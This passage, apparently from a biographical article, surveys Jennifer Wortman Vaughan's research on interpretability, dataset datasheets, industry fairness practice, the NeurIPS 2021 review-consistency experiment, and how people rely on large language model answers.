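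*Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) offered little evidence that specialists do better. Vaughan wrote it with Harmanpreet Kaur, Wallach, Rich Caruana and two others, and it received an honourable mention at CHI 2020. As she described the study to Radical AI, the team gave data scientists a dataset and a model into which they had planted common errors, along with tools that should have helped reveal them. The tools included the generalised additive model, which shows the separate effect of each feature, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features that contributed to it.

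The tools sometimes helped, but the data scientists often misused them and trusted them too much. They couldn't accurately describe the charts, even after a standard tutorial. Some charts should have made them suspicious, but they found ways to justify what they saw, and simply having an explanation made them more confident in the model. By 2022 Vaughan, Caruana and other colleagues had published a method that lets people edit a model as well as inspect it. She later returned to misplaced trust, this time in large language models.

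### Datasheets for datasets

Many of a model's faults begin in its data. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset should come with a document about its origins and limits. The idea came from electronics, where even the simplest component has a datasheet with its test results and recommended uses. Vaughan was one of seven authors, including Timnit Gebru, Wallach, Hal Daumé III and Kate Crawford. They circulated a draft in March 2018 and published the final version in December 2021.

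The people who make a dataset write its datasheet by answering questions in seven groups:

- **Motivation:** why they made the dataset, and who paid for it.
- **Composition:** what it contains, what is missing, and whether it identifies groups such as age or gender.
- **Collection:** how they got the data, what they paid any workers, and whether the people in it consented.
- **Preprocessing:** how they cleaned and labelled the data, and whether they kept the original.
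- **Uses:** what others have done with it, and what nobody should do with it.
- **Distribution:** who can have it, and under what licence.
- **Maintenance:** who will correct errors, and how users will hear about them.

Gebru and colleagues wanted the process of writing a datasheet to be useful in itself, so they opposed automating the answers. Someone who reads the questions before collecting data can still change the plan. The finished datasheet helps other people decide whether the data suits their purpose. Gebru and colleagues cited a study of commercial programs that classified faces by gender. The programs' error rates were close to zero for lighter-skinned men and as high as 33% for darker-skinned women. A question about which groups a dataset covers could alert a developer to that kind of risk.

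They revised the questions for about a year, partly by testing them with product teams at two large technology companies. The teams tended to skip a separate section on law and ethics, so the authors moved those questions into the other sections. They also reworded yes-or-no questions and, on a lawyer's advice, replaced questions about legal compliance with factual ones.

Microsoft, Google and IBM began trying datasheets internally, and researchers at Google and IBM developed similar documents for models and AI services. These efforts are evidence of interest, but they don't show whether datasets improved. Gebru and colleagues acknowledged several obstacles. Datasheets take time to write, and they might reveal a company's trade secrets or expose it to legal risk. Teams probably won't write them unless the work fits into their existing tools. Someone who assembles a dataset from websites often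 can't find out who the people in it are or ask for their consent, and nobody can foresee every misuse.

In 2022 Vaughan, Amy Heger, Wallach and two others published a study of what practitioners need from data documentation and what they find hard about it. Other research from that time suggests that difficulty with documentation was widespread. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites interviews with 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, who named documentation as one of the biggest challenges in building and deploying machine learning systems. According to that research, the documentation of public datasets was never enough for the teams building models to understand the data.

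Vaughan co-wrote a 2023 paper on a machine-readable version of the original datasheet questions. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) cites that paper. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) treats datasheets as an existing standard and adds a few questions about security.

### Fairness work inside companies

In 2018 Vaughan, Wallach, Daumé and Dudík took on Kenneth Holstein, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, as an intern. They wanted him to design an interface for tools such as Fairlearn, software that measures whether a model treats groups differently. He began by asking practitioners what they needed. Their answers differed so much from what the team had expected that it dropped that plan and studied the gap between research and practice instead.

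In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 large companies and then surveyed 267 practitioners. The paper appeared at CHI in 2019. Most interviewees' teams turned first to the training data to fix fairness problems, whereas researchers had mostly looked for ways to correct a model without changing its data. Among survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had collected more data.

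Collecting the right data was often difficult. A team that built software for grading essays wanted more high-scoring essays by African American students, but couldn't find them without paying people to score everything. Another team knew that its image captioning system misidentified celebrities from some countries. Nobody on the team could recognise those celebrities, so they couldn't check new photographs.

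Many fairness measures require each user's race or gender, which companies often don't know and sometimes can't legally ask for. One hiring company built a program to guess sex and ethnicity from names and internet addresses, then decided not to use it. Teams often learned of serious problems only from customer complaints or the press.

Teams solved some problems simply, without changing the model. When one captioning system kept labelling female doctors as nurses, its team replaced both words with "healthcare professional". Users resisted other solutions. When a web search team tried to make its pictures of chief executives less uniformly white and male, many users thought it was wrong to alter the results.

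Only 21% of survey respondents said their team gave fairness a lot of priority or more, while 36% said it gave none. These figures may be too favourable, because the sample may have been unusually motivated. Holstein and colleagues found participants partly through personal contacts, and for the interviews they also approached teams whose products had already received bad publicity. Many others refused to be interviewed because they feared leaks.

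Wallach said in the 2025 podcast that the variety of products had surprised them, because academic work on fairness was then mostly about models that predict things like who will repay a loan. Generative AI has since made that variety obvious.

One interviewee pointed out that developers had a kind of checklist for accuracy but nothing similar for fairness. Vaughan next worked on fairness checklists with Michael Madaio, Luke Stark and Wallach. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, they used co-design, in which the people who will use a tool help design it. The paper won a best paper award at CHI in 2020.

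A checklist can remind a team to test for unfairness, but the earlier interviews suggest that it can't supply missing demographic data or knowledge of another culture, or make managers reward the work. One interviewee had compared notes with other teams in the same field and found each problem too specific for a general list of best practices. Holstein and colleagues warned that technical tools need to come with changes in company processes, policies and education. Madaio, Vaughan and Wallach continued this work with a 2022 study of how practitioners assess fairness and a 2024 study of how they adapt checklists to their own circumstances.

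Vaughan also worked with Solon Barocas, another Microsoft colleague. In 2021 they published a paper with Wallach and five others on disaggregated evaluation, which means measuring a system's performance separately for different groups of people. In 2022 they and three others published a tool to help machine learning researchers recognise and describe the limitations of their own work.

### Company policy and regulation

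Vaughan and Wallach became involved in Microsoft's early work on responsible AI through their projects on interpretability and fairness. Vaughan co-chaired the transparency working group of Aether, the company's advisory body, and Wallach co-chaired the one on fairness. Vaughan's group dealt with interpretability, datasheets and transparency notes, which describe what a Microsoft product can do and where it fails. Both helped shape the company's internal Responsible AI Standard. Vaughan said in the 2025 podcast that their research directly influenced company policy.

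In November 2018 Wortman Vaughan gave a keynote on fairness and intelligibility at a hearing on algorithms and AI held by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency. In 2021 she was a panellist at a White House event on AI and democratic values and at a Federal Reserve conference on AI in consumer finance.

In a 2020 interview with Radical AI, Wortman Vaughan divided transparency into three parts, adapting a scheme from a European Union expert group. Developers should record their choices and assumptions, tell others how they use machine learning and where it falls short, and make sure people can understand the system well enough for their own purposes. She preferred to call the last part "intelligibility" rather than "explainability", the expert group's term, because a system has to be intelligible to somebody and explanations aren't the only way to achieve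 that.

Wortman Vaughan, speaking for herself and not for Microsoft, was wary of broad regulation of transparency. She argued that the right approach depends on the people and the setting, so a strict general rule could be a poor fit. She thought standards made more sense in areas that governments already regulate heavily, such as housing and loans. Where openness might help people game a system or expose trade secrets, a company could disclose which kinds of information a model uses without publishing all its details.

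Her employer had an obvious interest in flexible rules, but her experiments support part of the argument for them. A company could have used the clear apartment model to meet a simple requirement to show how a model works, even though the model's clarity made its worst mistakes harder to correct. This is a reason to test disclosures on the people they are for, and a regulator could also require such tests.

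### NeurIPS 2021

In 2021 Vaughan was one of four program chairs of NeurIPS, which received 9,122 submissions that year. The chairs introduced a checklist for authors on reproducibility, ethics and the effects of research on society. They also ran an experiment on their own decisions, in which they picked 10% of the papers at random and sent each to two separate committees, neither of which knew about the other. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment.

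The committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of the 882 papers analysed, or 23%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, 50.6% were rejected by the other, so a second round of reviewing would have changed about half the programme.

The committees still agreed more often than they would have by chance. Each accepted about 22.7% of the papers. If they had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on 35.1% of papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773), and the second committee would have rejected 77% of the first one's choices. The disagreement rate fell to 16% when the chairs counted certain borderline decisions as agreement.

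The committees agreed least about the top papers. One committee chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, with only 3 in common. A more selective conference would therefore probably be more arbitrary. Reviewers agreed just as rarely about which papers needed ethical review. One set of reviewers flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, with only 3 in common.

The organisers of the 2014 conference had run a similar experiment on 166 papers and found 25.9% disagreement. Submissions had grown more than fivefold since then, with no clear change in consistency. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that nobody can measure the quality of research very objectively and that a rejection shouldn't discourage authors too much. In a separate 2021 survey, co-authors disagreed roughly a third of the time over which of their joint papers was better.

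*The Review Lottery* (2026) has since estimated the noise in reviewing at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, from 2017 to 2025. In one of its simulations, two committees disagreed at almost exactly the rate that the NeurIPS chairs measured in 2021.

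## Work on generative AI and current role, 2023 to 2026

The models in Vaughan's apartment-price experiments were small enough to show in full on one screen. Large language models (LLMs), programs such as GPT-4 that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, are too large for that. The largest contain hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers. Vaughan worked on this problem with Q. Vera Liao, a colleague at Microsoft Research in Montreal who studies how people interact with AI. Their paper, *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Wortman Vaughan, 2023), examines which established ways of making AI systems understandable would still work for LLMs. The *Harvard Data Science Review* published it in February 2024.

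### Transparency for large language models

An older model usually does one job, such as pricing an apartment, while an LLM can summarise a report, write code or plan a trip. Even its makers can't fully predict what it can do until they try it. It may give different answers to the same question, and its provider may update it without explaining the changes. The training data is too large for anyone to describe completely, and companies keep much of what they know about it secret. Many products also combine an LLM with a search engine, filters or other models, so understanding the LLM may not be enough to understand the product.

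More people also need to understand these systems, and they need different information. A company building a product has to decide whether a model suits that product, while a user has to decide when to believe an answer. A person named in an AI-written article may want to contest it. Someone who generates poems for fun may need very little information. Liao and Wortman Vaughan argue that any disclosure should be judged by whether it helps a particular group do what it is trying to do.

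They weighed four approaches. One is model reporting, which documents models roughly as datasheets document datasets. A standard report lists a model's inputs, outputs and intended uses, but these are hard to pin down when a model has so many. Companies often show sample prompts and responses instead, and a flattering selection can mislead people.

Publishing test results has a similar problem. One collection, built by more than 400 researchers, has over 200 language tasks, which produce more results than most readers can interpret. Results for the original model may not hold after a developer adapts it, and only a study with users can show whether the finished product helps them.

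Explanations are harder still, because an LLM will readily produce one that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Liao and Wortman Vaughan reprinted an example from other researchers in which an early GPT-4 gave plausible but contradictory explanations for its translations into Portuguese. Asked to translate "The doctor is here", it chose the masculine noun and, when asked why, said that the masculine is usually the default. It then listed "teacher" among the professions whose default is feminine. In a new session, it translated "teacher" as masculine and gave the same rule about masculine defaults as its reason.

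The last approach is to communicate uncertainty. An LLM assigns a probability to each word it might write next, but this isn't the probability that its answer is true. If a correct answer has many synonyms, each may get a low probability. Vaughan, Liao and others had compared two ways of highlighting uncertainty in a study of 30 programmers using a code-completion tool. Highlighting the code to which the model had assigned the lowest probability gave little benefit. The programmers worked more efficiently when the tool highlighted the code that a second model, trained on past edits, predicted they would change.

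### An experiment on expressions of doubt

A chatbot can also express doubt in words. Sunnie S. Y. Kim, a Princeton researcher, studied the effect of such wording, mostly during an internship at Microsoft. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which lists Vaughan as the last of five authors, reports an experiment with 404 people on Mechanical Turk.

Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could consult any source. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers from a fictional search engine, which were right for four questions and wrong for four. In one of these groups, half of the answers opened with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and in another, half opened with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the phrases did not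 indicate which answers were right.

| Group | People | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% | 2.13 |
| AI, first-person hedges | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.10 |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% | 2.03 |
| No AI | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% | 1.57 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. A further analysis suggested that accuracy rose because people accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. The impersonal hedges had smaller effects that weren't statistically significant. However, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two hedged groups, so the evidence that the word "I" itself made a difference is weak.

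People in the first-person group were about as accurate on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%), so the phrases may have made them more careful in general. They rated their willingness to use the system in future at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges. This gives companies a commercial reason to leave such phrases out.

The group without AI did best and was fastest. In that group, 93% searched the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged AI answers. These results are weak evidence about AI search in general, because the researchers had made sure that half of the AI's answers were wrong.

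The size of these effects is specific to the systems of 2023. Kim and colleagues took the AI's answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing that July and ran the experiment in September, when many people had little experience with chatbots. Systems have improved a great deal since. If a system is nearly always right, hedges placed at random will mostly make people doubt correct answers. The advice to test the wording on users before release still applies.

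### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues then studied features that chatbots already had. They first had 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions in June 2024. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks. People ended up agreeing with it in nine of those, with an average confidence of about 6 out of 7.

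One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the first square held one grain and each square after that held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. One participant accepted its answer at first and noticed the mistake only after checking sources. Nine of the 16 participants took ChatGPT's explanations as at least a partial account of how it had reached its answers, although nobody can verify this by reading the explanations.

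In August 2024, the researchers recruited 308 American adults online for the main experiment. They invented an AI system called Theta and gave each person eight difficult yes-or-no questions, each with a response from Theta. The responses covered every combination of a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation (supporting details for the answer), and with or without three links to sources. Participants could open the links but not search for themselves.

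| Theta's response | People correct when Theta was right | People correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Fluent explanations, the usual format of chatbot answers, made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, which is what appropriate reliance means. In the first experiment, by contrast, a system that expressed doubt could make people more careful even when the doubt was misplaced.

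Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, even people who opened a link usually gave the wrong answer, though they were right more often (37.0% of the time) than those who had links but didn't open them (24.2%). This difference doesn't prove that opening links helped, since careful people may be more likely to open them. The links in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, whereas chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't support what they say.

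Kim and colleagues note that the best format depends on how accurate the system is. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much, assuming people would behave the same way with a better system. If the system is right half the time, people shown only sources answer 52.6% of questions correctly, compared with 51.5% for people shown sources and an explanation. If it is right 90% of the time, the figures are 69.2% and 74.2%. The two formats lead to equally accurate answers when the system is right about 57% of the time. With a system that is right 90% of the time, people would do better still by always agreeing with it, but they would then miss all of its mistakes. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the mistakes are.

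People also did better when Theta's explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself. They were right 30.3% of the time in those cases, compared with 16.7% when the explanation was consistent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. In one, Theta said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. The contradictions had arisen naturally in only three questions, so something else about those questions could account for part of the difference. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find contradictions and highlight them for users. The paper received an honourable mention at CHI 2025.

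### Evaluation as social science

Both experiments measured reliance by counting how often people gave the same answer as the AI. Many things people want to know about generative AI are harder to count. In the Microsoft Research podcast, Wallach gave diagnostic ability and harmful content as examples, and compared them to democracy in political science or personality traits in psychology. People disagree about what such concepts mean, so a test can produce a precise number even when no one is quite sure what it measures.

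Wallach led a position paper on this problem, with Vaughan among its 20 authors. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argued that researchers who evaluate generative AI should borrow from the way social scientists measure contested ideas. They presented the paper at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. An earlier workshop version, from Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, names four levels. Kim's experiments can serve as an illustration:

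1. The background concept is the broad idea, with all the meanings people attach to it. Here it is relying on AI too much.
2. The systematized concept is an explicit definition, such as accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong.
3. The measurement instrument is the procedure. Researchers show people wrong answers and record whether their final answers match.
4. The measurements are the individual results, such as one person's answer to one question.

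According to Wallach and colleagues, machine learning researchers tend to jump from the first level to the third. The medical experiment shows why that is risky. People who never saw the AI's answers still gave the same answers as the AI 58.4% of the time. A match alone therefore doesn't prove that anyone relied on the AI, so the researchers had to compare groups.

One objection to the proposal is that it is too slow. Companies replace their models quickly, so a team that must first agree on what counts as harmful may finish after the model it meant to test has been replaced. Some disagreements about harm or fairness may never end, but the framework allows teams to use different definitions as long as they state them. It doesn't settle who chooses the definition behind a result that a company advertises or a regulator relies on. Wallach and colleagues want people with different perspectives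 to join the debate over concepts, but that will change little unless the organisations running the tests listen to them.

### Agency and critical thought

Vaughan said in the podcast that she started with overreliance because it is relatively easy to measure, at least in the short term. She now wants to know how AI affects people's ability to think critically and make their own decisions, possibly over many years. She doesn't think anyone yet knows how to measure that at scale.

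*"Helping Me Versus Doing It for Me"*, a study of science journalists that Wortman Vaughan wrote with Sachita Nishal, Mina Lee and Nicholas Diakopoulos, appeared at CHI in April 2026. In a post that month, she described its subject as the way LLM writing tools reshape journalists' agency, meaning their ability to exercise independent judgement in line with their values. An accurate tool could still reduce that agency, for example by choosing the angle of a story, an editorial decision the journalist would otherwise make.

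She has also worked on AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. Gagan Bansal, Vaughan, Eric Horvitz and five others wrote *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, a technical report that Microsoft's publication list dates to December 2024. Vaughan spoke on the same subject at a workshop in October 2025, including how interpretability researchers could help. She and Liao had already raised one difficulty in their 2023 paper, which is that if an LLM buys something for a user, a full explanation has to cover the model's behaviour, the shop's stock and prices, and how the model came to request that product.

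Two more of her 2025 papers look at the people who build AI. One, with Shivani Kapania and two others, examines the growing use of synthetic data in AI development. The other, with Wesley Hanwen Deng and Solon Barocas, is about helping industry researchers assess and address the harm their own work might do. It received an honourable mention at CSCW, a conference on computer-supported cooperative work.

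### Current role and public views

In November 2026, Wortman Vaughan's website gave her title as Senior Principal Research Manager and listed "AI and meaningful human engagement" first among her research themes. Her Microsoft profile in July 2026 placed her in the FATE group and described her as a close collaborator of the Sociotechnical Alignment Center (STAC), the applied science team Wallach runs to put responsible AI research into practice.

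Wortman Vaughan has sat on the steering committee of FAccT, the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, since 2017, and was a program co-chair in 2025. She also mentors students and early-career researchers, and Kim's first experiment grew out of a Microsoft internship. In November 2025 she advertised FATE internships and postdoctoral positions for summer 2026.

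Vaughan describes her passion as "AI that augments, rather than replaces, human abilities." In the podcast, she said she was not a natural optimist, but that in the best future she could imagine, AI "helps people grow and flourish." It would help them learn and come up with ideas while protecting their ability to decide for themselves. She said "we're not going to achieve this future by default" and called for design principles for people who build AI systems and guidance for those who use them.

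In that conversation, she listed several risks besides wrong answers. People may lose skills or never develop them, as pilots can when they depend on autopilot, and she thinks this has already begun in many fields. Their ideas may become less varied. They may also lose what she called joy by handing over the parts of their work that they like. Her experiments don't test these risks, since each participant spent about 15 or 20 minutes on eight questions. They do suggest that careful thought takes time, which may be unwelcome to a company that sells its product as a way to save time. In the second experiment, when Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, people spent 1.39 minutes on a question if it provided sources and 0.89 minutes if it didn't.

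She did not discuss catastrophic risk in the podcast. Her 2023 paper with Liao touches on alignment, meaning training intended to make a model safer or more usable. She and Liao wrote that companies should make this training transparent because it can govern how a model behaves and because the public and regulators need to be able to scrutinise it.

They also wrote that transparency could get lost as companies faced pressure to be first to market, in what some of the press called an "AI race". Preventing that might take stronger internal governance or outside regulation. They thought it might be impossible to overcome the secrecy around commercial models without rules that force companies to disclose more. In 2020 Vaughan had been wary of broad transparency rules because people's needs differ so much. The positions are compatible, since a regulator could require disclosure and let its form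 vary with the audience, but the later one gives regulation a larger role.
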